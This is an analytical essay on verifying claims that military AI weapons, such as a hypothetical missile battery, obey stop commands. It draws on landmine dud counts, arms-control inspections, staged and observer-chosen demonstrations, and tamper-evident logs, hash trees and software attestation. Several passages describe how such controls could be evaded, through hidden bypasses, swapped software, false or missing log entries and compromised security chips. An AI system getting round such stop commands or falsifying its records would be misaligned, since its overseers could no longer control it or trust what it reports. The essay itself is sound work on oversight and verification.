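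In its reply, the Department of Defense (2002) accused GAO of making "assertions and speculations that are not based on fact". It said the contractor had misidentified weapons and confused their names. For example, the contractor had reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO acknowledged that nobody had resolved this discrepancy, but answered that the department had offered no alternative data. A Pentagon project manager who visited the clearance work had also considered the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

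The objection about the anti-tank mines is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the other types. The contractor reported 1,046 duds from the Gator, a mine that aircraft scatter, and the services said they had dropped 116,770 Gators. At the official failure rate, about 12 duds should have been left in the whole war zone. Poor record-keeping can't explain the difference either. To leave 1,046 duds at that rate, American aircraft would have had to drop more than ten million Gators, but the entire stockpile in 1990 held fewer than 700,000.

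Both sides could be right if the 99.99% covered only mines that had armed, though the department's letter did not offer this explanation. In tests of the Gator, about 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. At those rates, 116,770 mines would include several thousand duds, more than enough to account for those in the contractor's sector. The 99.99% would then be true but completely misleading about what people would find on the ground. The contractor's staff treated the duds as dangerous, and some believed they had seen Gators explode by themselves more than a year after the war.

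The count in Kuwait is weaker evidence about the batteries, because the battery in a mine that fails to self-destruct can still run out on time. Testing every mine before delivery may not be possible either. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against landmines, described an American system whose engineers could not build a device to check each mine's self-destruct mechanism with complete accuracy. Citing court documents, it said 40% of that system's anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds.

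American commanders did not treat the mines as almost perfectly reliable. Some were reluctant to use any mines on ground their own troops might have to cross. They also had reason to doubt that anyone would tell them where the mines were. According to an Army review that GAO quoted, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them, and ground units later found themselves inside the minefields.

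### How far the comparison carries

A mine's timer is far simpler than a stop command for an AI system. It does not depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam or on a person noticing that something is wrong, and contractors do not update its software every few months. If states overstated the reliability of timers, outsiders have good reason to be careful with claims about AI stop commands.

But the tenfold gap in Lebanon cannot be used to estimate how much worse a stop command would perform in war than in tests, because bomblets have to survive being fired from a gun and nobody can inspect them afterwards. A missile battery's crew can try the stop command every morning and call an engineer if it fails. The ministry could also copy the feature that makes self-deactivation attractive, by designing the missile battery so that its permission to fire expires unless an officer renews it. Losing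 the radio link would then stop the battery, although an enemy could exploit this by jamming the link.

The biggest difference from military AI is that a failed mine or submunition leaves physical evidence. A dud can lie in a field for years, and the researchers in Lebanon could count duds without Israel's help. If a missile battery does not stop when ordered, the only trace may be an entry in a log that the ministry controls. There will also be far fewer cases to count. American forces used 118,000 mines in one war, whereas the officers of a battery might send twenty stop orders, too few to reveal a failure rate of 1% even if the ministry published every result.

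### What became of the exemptions

In 2007 governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, and some wanted to exempt those with good test results. Britain proposed to ban only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism such as self-destruction. Others suggested a maximum failure rate, often 1%. In separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Germany proposed a limit of 1% for "dangerous" duds. King and colleagues calculated that this limit could permit a total failure rate of 10% or more. They also argued that nobody could verify a limit on failure rates without common test rules and intrusive monitoring, which few states would accept.

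The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in May 2008, has no exemption based on a failure rate. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. An M85 shell holds 49 bomblets, which are too many and too light to qualify. An inspector could confirm this by opening one shell, without firing any. The separate talks ended in 2011 without an agreement.

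The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does not exempt self-destructing anti-personnel mines either, though Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that some countries have recently left it. The United States joined neither treaty. In 2020 it allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in the world. Its 2022 policy did not exempt them from the restrictions on anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*. In December 2025, a memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, replaced that policy. The memo permits scattered anti-personnel mines only if their self-destruction and self-deactivation comply with Amended Protocol II, so the protocol's 1996 limits still help determine which mines American forces may use.

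In March 2026 weapons experts reported that the United States had scattered self-destructing anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran. *Understanding Landmines*, published by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, calls this the first major American use of anti-tank mines since 1991. If Iranian clearance teams count the mines that failed to self-destruct, an adversary will have its own figure to compare with the American one.

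## Demonstrations in front of foreign observers

Outsiders can't count a missile battery's failures to obey stop orders the way they can count duds in a field, so a foreign officer who doubts the ministry's test report may ask to see the stop command work. Suppose the ministry invites her to a base on a clear morning, where she stands behind the crew of one battery loaded with dummy missiles. Technicians feed a simulated airliner into the radar picture, and the battery locks on to it. An officer presses a button, and three seconds later the battery drops the track.

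The visitor now knows that a stop mechanism exists, at least in this battery. She timed it with her own watch, so she does not depend on the ministry's choice of when to start the clock. A dishonest official could have invented a test report alone, but faking the demonstration would have required help from the crew and probably the contractor. The ministry also took a risk, because it could not have hidden a failure from her.

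The observer has learned much less about the rest of the claim. One successful shutdown is almost no evidence of reliability, and she does not know whether the other batteries run the same software. She has learned almost nothing about whether a commander would press the button during a raid, because the officer in the demonstration had orders to press it.

The biggest weakness is that the host chose the battery, the day and the conditions. The contractor's engineers may have spent a month working on that battery, and the crew may have rehearsed all week. Nobody was jamming the radio link.

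### How much a pass should change an observer's mind

A stop command is "sound" if it works across the whole fleet in the conditions the ministry claims, and "unsound" if it works only in some batteries or only in easy conditions. Suppose the observer has no idea which kind she is seeing, so she gives each a 50% chance. Suppose also that a sound system passes a demonstration 99% of the time, and an unsound one passes a staged show 80% of the time, because the host picks a battery that works but something can still go wrong on the day.

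If 200 ministries each staged a demonstration, half with reliable systems and half with unreliable ones, on average 99 of the reliable systems would pass, and so would 80 of the unreliable ones. Reliable systems would account for 99 of the 179 passes, so seeing a pass would raise an observer's confidence that a system is reliable only from 50% to about 55%.

In an observer-chosen test, the visitor picks the unit, the moment or the conditions. If only one battery in five would stop properly, a visitor who picks at random will see an unsound system pass 20% of the time. With 99 passes from sound systems and 20 from unsound ones, a pass raises the visitor's belief that the system is sound to about 83%.

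The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If p is her belief before the test, s the chance that a sound system passes and u the chance that an unsound one does, then:

belief after a pass = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

The result depends heavily on where the observer starts.

| Belief before the test | After a staged pass | After an observer-chosen pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% | 83% |
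| 90% | 92% | 98% |

An officer from a hostile neighbour might start out believing there is a 10% chance that the system is sound. After it passes one test that she chose, she should still think it is probably unsound. If she could come back and choose again, a second pass would raise her estimate to about 73% and a third to about 93%, provided each test gave the system a fresh chance to fail. Repeating a staged demonstration does not help in the same way, because a battery that the contractor has prepared for visitors will pass each time for the same reasons.

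A failed shutdown is informative even at a staged demonstration. If sound systems fail 1% of the time and unsound ones 20%, an observer who began 50% confident that the system was sound should be only about 5% confident after seeing it fail. Host ministries know this too, and one that doubts its own system will cancel the visit or keep rehearsing. Visitors should ask how many times the ministry has postponed a demonstration, and why.

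These percentages are only illustrative, and the 20% depends on how widespread the fault is. If nine in ten batteries would stop properly, a random one will pass 90% of the time, and a single pass will raise the observer's confidence from 50% to just 52%. Testing one random battery will probably expose a fault that affects most of the fleet but miss a rare one.

### Inspectors who chose the missile themselves

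Russia and the United States used a version of the observer-chosen test for years under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile can carry several warheads, and satellite images cannot show how many are under its nose cone.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warhead counts. At the start of an inspection, the host declared the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then selected one missile, and the host had to let them see how many warheads it carried. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year.

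The host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. If a state had understated the warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks in a year would have had about a 65% chance of catching at least one false figure. The U.S. State Department argues that the risk of being caught could deter a state from making false declarations.

The ministry could copy the procedure by giving the visitor a signed list of every battery at the base, with the software version and claimed stopping time for each, and then letting her pick one. But a technician might be able to load different software in a few minutes, whereas a crew would struggle to remove a warhead while inspectors were crossing the base. The visitor should therefore go straight to the battery she has picked and stay with it until the test ends.

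Even a well-designed inspection depends on the host continuing to admit inspectors. Russia has not allowed American inspectors onto its bases since 2022, so the U.S. State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. The department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of the year.

### The duty to demonstrate new weapons in Europe

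European states already have a rule about showing new weapons to each other. It is part of the Vienna Document 2011, a set of confidence-building measures agreed in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, the United States and nearly every country in Europe. The document is politically binding, meaning states have promised to follow it but have not signed a treaty.

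The rule is in paragraph 31, and the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) gives its current wording. The first participating state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area the document covers, roughly Europe and Central Asia, must arrange a demonstration for representatives of all the other participating states. It must do so as soon as it can, and no later than one year after deployment begins. In exceptional cases, it may hold the demonstration before formal deployment to combine it with another event.

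The demonstration required by paragraph 31 has several gaps as a check on a stop command. Only the first state to deploy a type has to demonstrate it, so a second state that buys the same weapon and loads different software does not have to show it to anyone. The duty covers only new types, and a ministry is unlikely to describe a software update as a new type of weapon. The state has a year to hold the demonstration, so if it updates the software monthly, the guests could see the twelfth version. They also have no right to choose which unit they see or what it does.

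The document's list of major weapons includes battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft. The ministry could argue that a ground-based missile battery is none of these.

Political support for the Vienna Document is also weak. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, in a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), accused Russia of "selectively implementing" it to avoid openness about large exercises. Relations have since become far worse. On 5 December 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were unworkable until the causes of the security crisis had been dealt with, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil (*Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas*, 2026). She was not speaking about the Vienna Document in particular,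 but any change to it would need Russia's agreement.

Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon. The paper proposes that they voluntarily apply parts of it to military AI, and that states outside the OSCE set up similar arrangements. States would exchange information on their plans and budgets for military AI, use the document's existing contact points to explain accidents, and demonstrate new types of weapon that contain AI.

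Miotto's example of a demonstration is an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and changes it on the way. The host would explain what the vehicle can do that older models could not, without having to reveal the algorithm or the training data. Miotto thinks states might agree to this because it lets them show off. He doubts that they would admit to the limitations of their AI, especially in front of adversaries. He also considers the Vienna Document's rules on observing military exercises too intrusive to be a realistic model.

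This is a sensible reading of what governments will accept, but the resulting demonstration shows only that the system works. A vehicle that steers around a ditch does not show that its crew can stop it. Miotto also suggests that if a state flew an AI-guided drone along its border, the neighbours might care more about why it was there than about whether its software worked. That may be true of a surveillance drone, but neighbours have good reason to care about both the purpose and the software of a battery that fires without waiting for approval.

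He wants demonstrations to concentrate on hardware, because outsiders can watch it without seeing any code. This part of his argument does suit stop commands well, since observers can easily see whether the launcher fires. The ministry could show this without explaining how its AI recognises aircraft, although even the time the system takes to stop might be useful to an attacker.

### What a demonstration of a stop command would contain

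Suppose the ministry volunteered to demonstrate its batteries under paragraph 31, following Miotto's proposal. A few weeks before the visit, it would send the observers a written claim as specific as a good test report, to prevent later disputes about what counted as a failure.

The observers would receive the signed list of batteries and draw one by lot. Its regular crew would operate it, with no contractor engineers in the cabin. The missiles would be dummies that signal a launch electronically, because no host would risk a real launch.

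The host would bring perhaps twenty simulated raids, in some of which the battery makes a mistake, such as locking onto an airliner or an aircraft that has just identified itself as friendly. The guests would choose which raids to run, in what order and when. The crew would not know which raids contained a mistake.

The guests would need to see both kinds of stop. After the crew disengaged the battery from one target, the guests would check that it was still tracking the others. After the crew deactivated it, the guests would send in another simulated aircraft to check that it held its fire, because a battery that stops on command might start firing again when the next target appears.

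Some runs should take place in bad conditions. The observers might ask the host to jam or cut the radio link to see whether the battery stops by itself when it loses contact. The host would probably refuse some of these requests, since the strength of jamming that defeats a link is a military secret. A refusal is not evidence of a fault, but the record should list it, because the demonstration supports no claim about a condition that wasn't tested.

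A demonstration might fit into one long day with about ten runs. That is far too few to confirm a success rate such as 99%, but the observers could check whether the test report was believable. If the report gave an average stopping time of three seconds and the crew took nine in front of them, there would be a problem with either the report or the crew.

Afterwards the participating states could discuss the results in the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, as they can for other weapons.

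Allies can go further because they can take part in trials instead of just watching demonstrations. Australia, Britain and the United States, for example, have tested autonomous vehicles together since 2023 as part of AUKUS, their defence partnership. In a joint trial, an allied officer can sit at the console, send the stop order herself and see the faults that a host would remove before a formal demonstration. But these trials usually test whether vehicles can work together and complete a mission. An ally that wants evidence about whether the vehicles can be stopped should ask for the trial plan to include unannounced halts and recalls, and for their results to be recorded separately from the mission results.

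### Converted bombers and submarines under New START

The United States and Russia had a well-documented dispute over a demonstration involving American bombers and submarines. New START limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 700 could be deployed, and both had to meet these limits by February 2018. A country could do so by scrapping launchers and bombers or by converting them so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, after which they no longer counted toward the limits.

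The United States did this with 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles, four on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, and with 41 B-52H bombers. The work on the bombers was modest. TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), an article from an American defence news site, quotes a Russian letter that lists the steps. Technicians removed the switch that enables the nuclear codes and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, removed some cable connectors and capped the loose wires. On the submarines, the Navy removed certain components from the tubes and then sealed the tubes.

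The treaty's protocol required a state to carry out a conversion in a way that let the other state confirm the result. If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting state had to demonstrate it. But the protocol did not say that the demonstration had to convince the other state, or what would happen if it did not.

By the end of 2015 the United States had let Russian inspectors examine the first converted B-52H. It also showed them the altered tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia. American technicians had converted the rest of the bombers by 2017, according to Pawlyk's *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019).

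When Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met its own limits, it complained that it could not confirm that the American launchers and bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons. In December it wrote directly to members of the US Congress. In that letter, which TWZ quotes, Russia objected that the Air Force could quickly put the missing parts back into the bombers, and that it had no good way to verify that the other 40 bombers had been converted in the same way as the one its inspectors saw. It wanted the United States to count all the disputed bombers and tubes again.

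The United States replied that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible. Russian inspectors could return regularly to check that the changes were still in place. The United States also offered a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to convert the bombers back, and a closer look at the steel plates that sealed the submarine tubes. Russia called these offers "a step in the right direction" and asked for more.

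The American reading of the protocol was probably the better one, because the protocol let a state disable a launch tube by any of several methods, and removing launch equipment seems to have been one of them. But Russia was right that the United States could undo what Russian inspectors had seen. An inspector who finds the plate in place can't tell whether it will still be there a month later.

Russia also had reasons to remain unconvinced. TWZ points out that the same letter used the American conversions to play down Russia's own possible violations and argued that several new Russian nuclear weapons lay outside the treaty. The open dispute gave Russia something to bargain with. A ministry that shows its batteries to a hostile neighbour could face the same problem, since the neighbour may gain more from saying it is unsatisfied than from admitting that the stop command works. Agreeing in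 advance on what counts as a pass would let other governments see when the neighbour was being dishonest, though it would not prevent the dishonesty.

The two countries never resolved the objection, though they extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and its foreign ministry said the United States was "in material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Russia's stated reasons included the conversions, but also Western sanctions and restrictions over the war in Ukraine, so a better demonstration in 2015 probably would not have saved the inspections. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

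By then the Air Force had confirmed much of what Russia said about the bombers. In 2024 it estimated that restoring nuclear weapons to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 per aircraft. (Russia's figure of 41 may include aircraft in storage.) An Air Force official told reporters, "We know how to do it and it's relatively easy" (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Even so, the Air Force expected the work to last until 2029. After the treaty expired, the command that runs the bombers said it could convert the whole fleet if the president ordered it to (TWZ, *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). TWZ could not say how much effort it would take to reopen the submarine tubes.

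Under the treaty, the United States had promised to keep the bombers conventional but not to make them impossible to convert back, so none of this means that it cheated while the treaty was in force.

In one respect, a stop command is easier to demonstrate than these conversions were. The United States was trying to prove that its bombers could not do something, and inspectors can never look everywhere for a hidden way of doing it. The ministry only has to show that its batteries can stop, and one good test is real evidence of that. But if it also claims that nobody can bypass the stop command, it faces the same problem as the United States, because inspectors cannot check for every hidden bypass.

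Reversal is a bigger problem for the ministry than it was for the Air Force. Restoring a bomber's nuclear capability takes parts, technicians and time in a depot, and nuclear-capable B-52Hs currently have two easily visible antennas on the rear fuselage. A contractor could disable a battery's stop command with a software update the day after the visitors went home, and the battery would look the same.

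## Logged records and proof of which software was tested

Once a visitor has gone home, she can't see whether the contractor has changed the battery. The ministry could keep sending her regular reports of which software each battery is running, along with a log in which the batteries record every stop order. Both would come from machines the ministry owns, so she would also need a way to detect tampering.

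### What the log has to hold

A log entry that reads "stop command successful" is no more useful than the same sentence in a test report. An outsider needs to follow the order from the officer's console to the launcher. Here is a record of one stop, after the battery has locked on to an airliner:

| Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:05 | Launcher | Locks on to aircraft 118 and enters firing mode |
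| 14:32:12 | Console | Officer sends the order to disengage from aircraft 118 |
| 14:32:13 | Launcher | Receives the order |
| 14:32:14 | Launcher | Drops aircraft 118 and leaves firing mode, with no missile launched |

The stop took nine seconds from the mistaken lock, just inside the ministry's ten-second limit. The officer spent seven of those seconds noticing the mistake and deciding what to do. The log can't show how long each took, because nothing in the battery records when she noticed.

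The record should also identify the battery, its software version, the state of the radio link, and the person or automatic trigger that sent the order. If jamming blocks an order, only the console will have a record of it, so the outsider needs the logs from both ends. The clocks at both ends also have to agree. If the launcher responded two seconds after the officer sent the order but its clock was three seconds behind, the logs would show it responding a second before the order was sent.

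### Hashes and hash chains

Even a complete log is poor evidence if the ministry can rewrite it after an accident. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that outsiders can detect later changes or deletions. They use a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper on checking compliance with limits on military AI, gives the Book of Genesis as an example. The common function SHA-256 turns all 39,808 words of the King James text into 64 characters, beginning 675d7731.

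The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash or find two files with the same hash. Someone who holds only the hash can therefore check later whether a file is the original.

A hash chain links the records in a log:

1. The battery writes its first record and hashes it.
2. It copies that hash into the second record, then hashes the second record.
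3. It copies the second hash into the third record, and so on.

If the ministry later alters the second record, that record's hash will no longer match the copy in the third. Correcting the copy changes the third record's hash, which then fails to match the copy in the fourth. Deleting a record breaks the chain in the same way.

A hash chain alone does not stop a ministry that holds the whole log from secretly altering an entry, because a computer can quickly recalculate every later hash. Once an outsider has a copy of a recent hash, they can use it to detect changes to earlier entries.

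*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes such chains for tracking American and Russian warheads. Each entry in a warhead's "passport" gives the time, place, operation and people responsible, along with the previous entry's hash. Neither country trusts a hash function chosen by the other, so the system uses an American and a Russian function side by side, and a forger would have to break both. Perry and colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty uses the system.

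Hash functions sometimes fail. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A ministry that could create two different logs with the same hash could hand over the hash and later produce whichever log suited it. With a sound function that produces 256-bit hashes, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a ministry that wanted to cheat would look for another way.

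### One number a day

A simple chain makes it hard for the ministry to release only one record, because an outsider checking an early record against the latest hash would need all the later records too. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. They wanted to let North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets.

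The ministry could use the same method for its logs. Suppose its batteries make eight records on 3 March. At midnight its computer does the following:

1. It adds a different secret random number to each record and hashes the result, which gives eight hashes, h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It does the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
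4. It hashes those two together to get a single hash for the day.

The ministry sends this final hash, a very long number, to the foreign officer. She can't learn anything about the day's events from it.

Two weeks later a newspaper reports that a battery almost fired on an airliner on 3 March. The ministry releases record 6, the stop in the table above, along with its random number and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The officer hashes record 6 with its random number to get h6. She then combines h5 with h6 to get h56, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the final hash.

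If her result matches the number she received on 3 March, the record is the one the ministry held that night. If someone has since changed the stopping time from 14:32:24 to 14:32:14, her result will be completely different. She can check this without seeing the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the check, so for a day with a million records she would need 20.

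The random numbers prevent guessing. The officer now holds h5, the hash of a record she is not supposed to see. If that record contained only a time to the nearest second, one of forty batteries and one of two outcomes, there would be about seven million possibilities for the day, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds to find the match. A long random number makes this search impossible. Philippe and colleagues also mix in a random number supplied by the outsider, so that she knows the state did not prepare the hash before she sent her number.

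With a daily number, the ministry has until midnight to alter the record of a near miss at 14:32. Sending a number every minute would leave it very little time.

The ministry could also prove something about the whole log without opening any of it. Perry attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each warhead entry, a mathematical demonstration that hidden data obey an agreed rule, such as that a warhead's journey must take a reasonable time. The ministry might adapt this to prove that every stop order in the log took effect within ten seconds. Perry's prototype took about 33 minutes to generate each proof, which is too slow for use during a battle but fast enough for a monthly report. The other country could check each proof in less than 25 milliseconds.

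### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) contains the best-known proposal for applying hashes to weapons in the field. It is a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. The paper concerns a treaty that would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow weapons that people operate remotely. The same drone could be either, depending on its software. Armed forces would not let inspectors read that software, and could replace it after the inspectors left. The paper therefore proposes checking, after a particular attack, whether a person ordered it.

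The operator's console would save the data from just before and during the attack order, including the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A "glass box" on the console, with hardware and software that anyone could study, would hash this record and add the time. The paper calls the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".

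Another glass box, on the weapon, would detect the shot and record when it happened. The console would send its identifier to this box immediately after the attack. If the weapon's box held the identifier, the console and weapon must have been in contact. The time recorded at the console would also have to be earlier than the time recorded on the weapon, because otherwise the operator's command could not have caused the shot.

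The state would keep the full records, and an international treaty organisation would hold only the identifiers. Its inspectors would visit regularly to collect the identifiers and check that the glass boxes were working and properly installed. If an attack looked suspicious, the organisation would ask the state for the record and compare it with the stored hash. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), a follow-up written with Altmann, Gubrud suggested that there could also be a quota of random checks.

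*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that the organisation wait some months, but probably not much more than a year, before asking for the records, so that they no longer help an enemy. Grounds for a challenge could include a reaction that seems too fast for a person, or a swarm that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators.

Their treaty would probably ban the ministry's batteries, because it would never allow a machine to attack people on its own, and many aircraft carry people. It would exempt some automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells. The recording method could still work for a stop command with one change. The glass boxes make a record when a weapon fires, but a successful stop may mean that no shot is fired, so the box on the launcher would have to record each stop order and any launch that followed it. Altmann thinks states could use the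 method as a confidence-building measure before any treaty existed, if a trusted intermediary held the hashes.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and sees political will as the main problem. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency in military AI, suggests that states may resist because they fear losing a technical edge and because too much openness could show an attacker how to corrupt a system's data or interfere with its operation. Marijan considers thorough audits by outsiders unlikely.

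Gubrud and Altmann reply to the secrecy objection that a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a time, so the thief could learn when and how often the weapons had fired. The ministry's daily number would not reveal this, because the ministry would send one whether or not anything had happened.

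Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, argues that nobody can clearly separate acceptable systems from those a treaty would ban. Calling a weapon defensive does not help, because an autonomous air-defence system can attack an airliner. This is a serious problem for a ban but a much smaller one for a stop log, which only has to record whether a weapon stopped when ordered to. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, described arms control for AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

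Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat, which is a more immediate weakness. The scheme also needs rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. He suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station before attacking, but this requires a working link.

### False entries and missing ones

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the ministry handed over the hash, but not that the record was ever true. If the contractor programmed the launcher to write "order obeyed" every time an order arrived, each false entry would still have a valid hash. Getting data that mutually distrustful parties can all accept is an open challenge for arms control, according to *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*.

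Perry's warhead passports also depend on honest entries. Perry argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead inventories accurate, since a mistake could lead to a lost or stolen weapon and foreign intelligence might expose a fake database. These reasons are weaker for a stop log. The ministry's engineers need accurate records to find faults, but the ministry could give them an accurate log and foreigners a false one. Foreign intelligence would also find the false log harder to expose, because a satellite might spot a warhead in the wrong place but can't see which aircraft a battery has locked on to.

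A hash chain can reveal that someone has deleted a record but not that the battery never wrote one. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones flying without a radio link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, so unwritten records may be common with them. The article discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that in about mid-2024 ten drones cut their link near the town of Chasiv Yar, then found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim. If it is true, nobody could have sent those drones a stop order after they cut the link, so no log would contain one.

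Philippe and colleagues propose a partial remedy for missing records. They cover North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points and give every point a place in the hash tree, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it could name the point and ask North Korea to reveal what it had declared for that point.

The ministry could do the same with time. One slot per minute for each of forty batteries makes 57,600 slots a day. Each slot would contain either a record or a sealed statement that nothing happened, and an outsider would need 16 hashes to check one. If the neighbour's radar saw a missile leave a battery at 14:32, the neighbour could ask the ministry to open that slot. If the slot held no record of the launch, the neighbour would know that one was missing. But this works only for events that outsiders can detect, and they would rarely know that a battery had ignored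 a stop order.

A log of stop orders also leaves out the occasions when nobody tried to stop the battery. It could show that the battery obeyed all twenty orders it received, yet omit five occasions when the battery locked on to the wrong aircraft and the officer did nothing. The log should therefore cover every engagement. Even then, a reviewer would need radar or flight data from elsewhere to identify the aircraft, since the battery's own identification may be wrong. She still could not tell whether the officer missed the error, hesitated or had orders not to interfere.

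Outsiders can get some evidence without the owner's logs. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes examining crashed or shot-down drones, which may still contain flight data, images and video. If a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously and that nobody could have recalled it. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often have no reference copy for comparison. The hostile neighbour could search the wreckage of the ministry's missiles for a receiver, but would learn nothing about the console.

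### Matching the fielded software to the tested version

The software version in a log entry may be only a label that the contractor typed in. Attestation provides better evidence, because a device in the battery signs a statement about which software it is running:

1. During the trials, the test agency hashes the battery's software and prints the hash in its report.
2. Later, the outsider sends a random number to a battery in the field.
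3. A security chip in the battery hashes the software that is running and signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key stored in the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature with a matching public key, then compares the hash with the one in the test report.

The signature is needed because the ministry knows the correct hash and could otherwise send it from any laptop. The random number prevents the ministry from reusing last month's answer.

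Mittelsteadt describes something close to this for military drones. After inspecting a drone, inspectors would keep a hash of its code. A device on the drone, which he calls theoretical, would occasionally hash the code again and broadcast the result so that an observer could see whether the code had changed.

If the hashes match, the battery has the tested software, including any faults that the tests missed. A mismatch doesn't show what has changed, because either correcting a spelling mistake on the display or removing the stop command would produce a completely new hash. Since updates can invalidate earlier test results, the ministry would have to publish a new hash and new test evidence for every version.

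Mittelsteadt's paper suggests reducing this problem by hashing only the part of the system that matters to inspectors. If the stop command is in a simple outer program, as in runtime assurance, that program's hash would stay the same when the contractor updated the AI. Hidden bypasses would still be a problem.

### Whose hardware must be trusted

With attestation, the outsider has to trust the security chip. If the ministry's contractor made the chip, the contractor might have kept a copy of the secret key and could sign any hash. If the hostile neighbour supplied it, the ministry would fear that the chip leaked secrets or could disable the battery in a war. Even a trustworthy chip could be in a spare computer in a hangar, running the tested software and answering every request, while the battery ran something else. Someone would have to confirm that the chip was connected to the launcher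 and seal it in place.

Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked on a similar problem since around 1990. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it would also reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements but displays only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that the host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host can't fake the result. They wrote that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a device that met both requirements.

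Each side wants to examine the device, and each examination is a chance to tamper with it. The host has to check the device for leaks and safety hazards before it goes near a warhead. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this check a "prime opportunity" for the host to tamper, especially if the inspector is not in the room.

Modern chips make the problem worse because nobody can fully inspect them. Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and the chip's designers could hardly have planted a secret switch meant for warhead inspections decades later. The device could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two or three minutes.

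Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used no digital processing. Their circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, and sensitive signals reach only 15 of them. Inspectors can X-ray the parts or take them apart. In tests, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. But someone could swap a part in the factory or during shipping, and the researchers did not work out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the power supply.

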